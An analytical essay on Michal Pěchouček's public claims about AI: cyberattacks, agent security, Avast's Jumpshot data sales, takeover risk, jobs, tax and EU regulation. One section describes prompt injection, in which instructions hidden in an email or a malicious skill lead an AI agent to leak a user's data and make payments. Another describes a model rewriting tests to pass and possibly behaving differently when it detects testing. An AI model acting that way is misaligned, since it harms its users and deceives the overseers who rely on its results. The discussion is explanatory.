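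Another result shows how much basic maintenance can achieve. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the security chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, testers gave the model 50 categories of crashes in a component of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded fully in 72.4 percent of attempts, but nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed those bugs, the figure fell to 4.4 percent. The model could still cause partial failures, and a large company runs thousands of programs with bugs of their own. But the result makes it hard to believe that even well-defended companies would be helpless.

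Later models are stronger. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent. Pěchouček's claim may therefore be closer to the truth now than it was in June, though the test doesn't involve security staff defending a company.

Brejlová's *Umělá inteligence už útočníkům nepomáhá jen s přípravou útoků, sama je provádí* described a report that found AI now carries out real-world attacks itself, in real time and with minimal human help. CDR.cz's *Hackeři získali s AI nebezpečnou výhodu. Americké úřady vydaly varování* reported on 2 December that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had warned of a growing number of AI-assisted attacks, in which hackers can hit several organisations at once and sometimes gain high-level access in under three hours. One of the tools causing alarm began on the code-sharing site GitHub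 as a little-known project for testing network security. Its developer removed the code in October, but copies had already spread.

These reports confirm what Pěchouček said in July about attacks run by AI. They also fit his premise that attacks are getting cheaper, since the tools spread by copying and AI does most of the attacker's work. They don't show that every corporation would fall to such an attack. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute stressed basic security: regular updates, strict access control and thorough logging. Many organisations neglect these basics, and an automated attacker can try one organisation after another.

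The other half of the asymmetry, that defence keeps getting more expensive, is only partly right, because AI has also made it much cheaper for defenders to find flaws. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June, and the starting price of a Mythos model fell by about two thirds between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2. The expensive part is now checking each report, writing a fix and getting everyone to install it. AI can help with the first two, but installation still depends on millions of organisations, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't installed the fix.

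### From a bad click to a compromised helper

Educating users does less to protect them when they rely on AI agents. An ordinary phishing email has to persuade a person to give away a password or make a payment. An agent with access to someone's mail and bank account reads the email itself, and may follow instructions hidden in it as if they came from its user. It could search the mailbox for private information, send it to the attacker and make a payment, all with permissions the user gave it. The user may not notice, and the agent will still have the same access afterwards.

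Knowing how to spot a fake message helps users little if an AI agent reads the message first. The important decisions now come earlier, when the user chooses an agent, its permissions and its add-ons. Requiring approval for every payment would help, but people who approve dozens of routine requests soon stop reading them.

In February, after Pěchouček had left, Gen (2026) published figures on this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can extend with "skills" (packages of instructions for particular tasks). Gen found more than 18,000 copies exposed to attack over the internet, and malicious instructions in nearly 15 percent of the skills it had seen. Siggi Stefnisson, Gen's chief technology officer for cyber safety, warned of "trusted AI assistants quietly turning into persistent insider threats".

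These figures come from a vendor's press release announcing tools that scan skills and offer vetted ones. An exposed copy is open to attack but hasn't necessarily been taken over. The 15 percent refers to skills Gen examined, and Gen doesn't explain in the release how it selected them or say how many people had installed the malicious ones. The danger is real, but the figures don't show how many users were harmed.

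Pěchouček has said little about consumers' agents. His recent remarks on agents mostly concern Czech research and industry, and his older advice on private data comes closest to addressing the problem. He told CXOTalk that large stores of personal data were "the wrong design of the Internet". He argued that people should keep their data in a secure digital wallet and that companies should be able to verify only what they need.

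### Jumpshot and trust in a security firm

Gen advises users to have their agents check each skill on Gen's website before installing it. Users then have to trust Gen as well as the agent, and Avast has already given them a reason for caution. To warn people about dangerous websites, a security program may need to see which sites they visit, and that information is also valuable to advertisers.

Avast collected users' browsing data through its antivirus software and browser extensions, and sold it from 2014 through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. After the press reported on these sales in January 2020, Avast announced it would close Jumpshot. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Avast on 22 February 2024. It alleged that Avast had promised to protect people from online tracking while Jumpshot sold detailed browsing records to more than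 100 other companies, without adequately informing users. The settlement required Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling or licensing browsing data from Avast products for advertising.

Pěchouček joined Avast roughly five years after the sales began and five months before the company decided to end them. The FTC brought its complaint against the companies and didn't accuse him of anything. When Avast hired him, chief executive Ondřej Vlček described research in AI, machine learning and cybersecurity as one of Pěchouček's core responsibilities, according to CTU (2019).

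The Jumpshot case is still awkward for Avast's public message at the time. In October 2019, while Jumpshot was operating, Pěchouček said on Avast's blog that he was passionate about privacy "as a human right" and that companies should help people recognise when someone was invading it. Getting better at spotting scams wouldn't have protected Avast's customers, because the software they had installed for protection was collecting the data.

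The digital wallet he proposed in 2023 would protect personal data better than a company's promise not to sell it, since a company can't sell data it never receives. The wallet would offer less protection when people use AI agents, because an agent is useful when it can read what is in the wallet, and an attacker who takes control of the agent can read it too.

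## Takeover, dependence, jobs and regulation

Pěchouček expects people to harm one another with AI before AI turns on them. He told AutoSAP in June 2026 that he doesn't believe an AI would attack people of its own will, at least not yet. He mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might one day rebel, and he didn't rule out a rebellion.

He is less consistent about which danger is the greatest. In the same interview he said the greatest risks were in cybersecurity, and gave Mythos as his example. A month earlier, in an interview with Goldbergerová (2026) for the magazine *Hrot*, he said the biggest danger is people gradually losing the ability to make their own decisions. He may consider dependence the more fundamental problem, even if cyberattacks are more urgent.

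Pěchouček has long expected people to cause trouble before AI does. In the July E15 interview that CTU reposted, he recalled saying around 2010 that AI couldn't "eat us alive" because we could do that ourselves. He thought new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators would come before advanced AI and affect its development. A pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine did come before ChatGPT, but neither slowed AI much.

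### Cheating without a will

His answer divides the danger into misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, and an AI acting of its own will, but some failures are neither. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the model might rewrite the tests instead. This can happen just because the model learned in training that passing tests earns a reward, even if nobody asked it to cheat and it doesn't resent people or want freedom.

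Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considers an AI takeover a serious risk. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

The example of the rewritten tests illustrates only the first part of this argument, that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted. A takeover would also require the model to pursue unwanted aims across many situations, hide them, and be capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

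Pěchouček's doubts about an AI's will don't rebut Christiano's scenario, which doesn't require one. The software agents built at CTU pursued goals for years without anything like a will. If AgentFly's developers had scored flight plans badly, its aircraft would have competently flown the wrong routes. A language model can also competently pursue the wrong goals, and nobody can write down its goals and check them.

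His order is probably right for now, since criminals are behind most of the harm AI does today. But the later danger could be larger, and TV Noe (2026) quoted him as saying that the impact of work on AI ethics and safety doesn't match the speed of AI's development.

### Persuasion and dependence

People could lose the ability to decide for themselves because AI manipulates them, or because they stop practising. In the May *FLOW* interview that CTU summarised, Pěchouček stressed manipulation by algorithms and said people must learn to resist it.

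Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument from an AI has used their judgement, not lost it. To test Pěchouček's claim, researchers would have to measure whether people who rely on AI for months become worse at weighing arguments without it.

Dependence may be the more serious problem, and his own advice is hard to reconcile with his warning. He told Czech Television in April, in the interview CTU reposted, that AI makes sense at every stage of a scientist's work, including reading the literature, testing hypotheses and writing the article. Human scientists should go on deciding which problems to solve. But they learn to recognise a good problem largely by reading papers and running experiments that fail. If AI does all of that, they may end up choosing only among problems that AI suggests.

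Pěchouček is aware of the tension between his support for regulation and his advice that universities be brave and try everything. In a May interview with *Vogue* that CTU (2026) reposted, he called himself a big supporter of AI safety and regulation, and said that in other fields he would measure twice and cut once. He thinks universities are so conservative that missing out is the greater danger. He is more cautious about children and patients. He signed a petition to restrict smartphones in schools, and he wants the country to train more psychologists so that fewer people use AI as a therapist.

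### Jobs and a tax on AI

Pěchouček told *FLOW* that the next five years would decide the stability of Western society. He expects AI to hit the middle class hardest, including programmers, lawyers and banking analysts. In July he told E15 that the five-year timeframe was a personal feeling, though more likely an understatement than an exaggeration.

He expects automation to leave some role for people. He argues that the "last mile" of automation, which would remove people from a process completely, is extremely expensive in both car production and software. In his view, workers will lose their jobs to people who can use AI rather than to AI itself.

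The last mile protects some jobs in a profession, but how many depends on whether demand grows as fast as each worker's output. If one programmer with AI can do the work of four, and customers want only twice as much software, half of the programmers are no longer needed.

He has also exaggerated how far the change has gone. In April he said that unemployment among science and engineering graduates in the United States was of a kind not seen for 20 years. In June he told AutoSAP that half of American software engineering graduates were unemployed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, using census data from 2023, put unemployment among recent graduates at 6.1 percent in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering. About 17 percent worked in jobs that don't normally require a degree. Even if they are counted as unemployed too,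 the total is below a quarter.

Those figures predate the spread of AI agents that write software, so the situation may well be worse now. But unemployment among computer science graduates would have had to rise about eightfold to reach half, so his April claim was much easier to defend. Overall US unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

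His case for taxing AI starts with states' heavy dependence on taxes on work. He told *FLOW* that if AI replaces workers, the lost revenue will have fatal effects on state budgets. He also warned property owners that their assets would lose much of their value if social harmony broke down.

A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. An employee costs a firm €60,000 a year, of which the state receives €24,000 in taxes and contributions. The firm replaces the employee with an AI system that costs €10,000 a year, so its profit rises by €50,000. At a rate of 21 percent, the state collects €10,500 in corporate tax on that profit, which leaves it €13,500 worse off before it pays any unemployment benefit. If competition forces the firm to pass the savings on to customers, the state collects less corporate tax from the firm. But if the employee soon finds a similar job, the state collects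 more in total than it did before.

The argument therefore depends on whether displaced workers find comparable work, which nobody knows yet. It also doesn't settle what to tax. A tax on each replaced worker would miss a new firm that never hired anyone. A tax on all AI spending would also apply to a hospital that uses AI to treat more patients. Taxing profits avoids both problems, but much of the profit may go to AI companies in other countries.

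Pěchouček complained in May that politicians were ignoring the subject. The Czech government is no longer entirely ignoring it. According to *prg.ai newsletter #61* (2026), the labour minister announced a group that will monitor AI's effect on different industries and prepare scenarios, though its announced task doesn't include tax.

His advice to students has also become harder to follow. In July he said that anyone who mastered basic disciplines such as mathematics and physics had nothing to fear from technological change. In November, a Czech Radio headline quoted him as saying that mathematics was under "brutal attack" from AI. The second statement is well supported. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in 1992–2025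 combined.

Learning mathematics doesn't guarantee a job, but it can still help people judge what an AI has produced. Pěchouček gave Czech Radio a similar reason for continuing to teach algorithms and complexity. He wants to change the teaching of programming immediately. He told *Vogue* that the current method was no longer relevant and that CTU should teach how people will program a year from now, though he doubted that anyone knew how to do this.

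### Regulating AI like a medicine

Pěchouček finds it senseless that opposition to AI regulation has become a political position. He points out that governments regulate food, medicines and cars, and that people take medicines they don't understand because those medicines are regulated. Since people don't understand AI either, he sees no reason to leave it unregulated. He wants to be sure, for example, that ChatGPT would never tell his children to jump under a train.

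The analogy shows well that regulators can demand evidence of safety without knowing exactly how something works. His own example is well suited to testing. If a developer runs n realistic conversations without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a chatbot gives such advice in fewer than one conversation in a million, it would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A developer can simulate that many conversations, although no drug company could recruit that many patients for a trial. It is difficult, however, to make the simulated conversations resemble those of a real child in distress.

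The analogy works less well for a general-purpose model, which can write a school essay in one conversation and attack a network in the next. A medicine has a dose and a list of conditions it treats, so a trial can measure whether it helps more than it harms. A general-purpose model has no such list, and its risks change when someone connects it to a bank account. People also search for ways around its safeguards. Unlike a tablet, a model might also behave differently in a trial if it detects that someone is testing it.

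He was wrong to call AI unregulated, at least in Europe. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets duties according to how risky each use of AI is. *AI Act v ČR*, a leaflet from the Czech telecommunications regulator ČTÚ, lists the practices the Act bans, including using hidden techniques to influence people without their knowledge, exploiting the vulnerability of children, and scoring citizens on their social behaviour. These bans already applied when he spoke to AutoSAP.

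Duties for developers of general-purpose models also took effect. *Partial effectiveness of the new Artificial Intelligence (EU) Act*, by the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, lists technical documentation, risk management and respect for copyright in training data. A duty to label AI-generated content followed in August 2026, and a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people took effect on 2 December.

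The most demanding rules, which cover high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

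A narrower version of his complaint is fair. A company can't sell a new medicine in Europe until a regulator approves it, but it can release a general-purpose model without approval. The Act requires developers to assess their own models, so regulating AI like medicine, if that is what he wants, would go considerably further than the Act does.

The ban on hidden techniques also covers only part of AI's power to influence people, because open persuasion is generally legal as long as the person knows they are talking to an AI.

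### The Czech dispute over the AI Act

Much of the argument about the Act has been over timing. The Czech government led the negotiations between member states in the second half of 2022 and came under pressure from both sides. In October, civil society groups told Deputy Prime Minister Ivan Bartoš in a joint letter, Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), that the draft lacked essential protections.

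Three weeks later, Czech companies and academic institutions asked him to slow down. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) argued that the definition of high risk was broad enough to cover many harmless uses. The signatories wanted most of the legal duties to fall on the firms that put AI to a particular use, because only those firms know what the use is. They also rejected a separate section on general-purpose AI, arguing that a developer can't foresee thousands of possible applications and so can't meet requirements that depend on them.

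The signatories didn't get more time. Eleven days later, the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the Czech text on to ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *Návrh nařízení Evropského parlamentu a Rady, kterým se stanoví harmonizovaná pravidla* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 23 days after the letter, and the case for leaving general-purpose models out of the law soon became much weaker. If the negotiation had lasted longer, the signatories might have ended up with stricter rules than the ones they were trying to stop.

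Their technical objection was good, though, and it also applies to the medicine analogy. The final Act partly addresses it, because its separate duties for general-purpose models don't depend on a single use.

Radim Polčák, a technology lawyer and vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, thinks the Act took effect too early. In E15's *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák*, he criticised the EU for amending the Act before it had fully applied. The postponement supports his view, because some firms had already prepared for the original deadline. He doesn't oppose European rules as such, and said that if this were only Czech law, nobody would talk to the Czechs about it.

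In ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025), however, more than 50 civil society groups, experts and academics warned that the delay would undermine hard-won rights. Pěchouček wants regulation soon, so his general position is closer to theirs than to Polčák's. But his analogy with medicines doesn't show which side is right. Medicines regulation works because trials have established methods, and comparable methods for AI are still being developed.

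### Europe's position

Pěchouček doesn't think excessive regulation is the main reason Europe is behind the United States and China in AI. The timing supports him on the AI Act, since American companies were ahead well before it came into force and its strictest duties still don't apply. Business groups complain that the rules will limit how European firms use AI, which could be true even if regulation didn't cause the original gap.

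He puts more weight on Europe's fragmented market. He told *Vogue* that start-ups have better conditions in the United States because it is unified, while the EU is not very integrated. Computing power is another weakness. E15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory* reported in July that the European Commission had opened a competition to build as many as seven very large AI centres. The Commission plans to put in €10 billion of public money and attract at least €20 billion from private investors. One of the bids is for a site in Prague.

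He supports building European language models, mainly because he thinks Europe needs key technologies at home. Jan Hajič of Charles University leads one such project, which brings together more than 20 research institutions. The AI Act shouldn't be much of an obstacle to it, because its models are meant to be open and the European Commission exempts free open-source models from most of the duties for general-purpose AI.

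The case for these models is less obvious than it was. Europeans can already download a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and run it on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best closed models. A much weaker European model won't make anyone independent if nobody wants to use it. It could still be useful for smaller languages, for researchers who need to know exactly what a model was trained on, and as a fallback if Chinese companies stop publishing theirs.

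Pěchouček is most confident about European science. In November he told Mareš that he believes in Europe, and in *Vogue* he called it a scientific superpower. He cited Horizon Europe, which he described as the world's largest research programme, and the scientists from Canada, Japan and Israel who apply to it. He thinks Europe now supports science better than the United States, which has been cutting its spending.

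One of his favourite examples shows why this may not be enough. Speaking to the Learned Society of the Czech Republic, he praised AlphaFold2, which predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins in two years. DeepMind's scientists developed it in London, but the result belonged to an American company because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.
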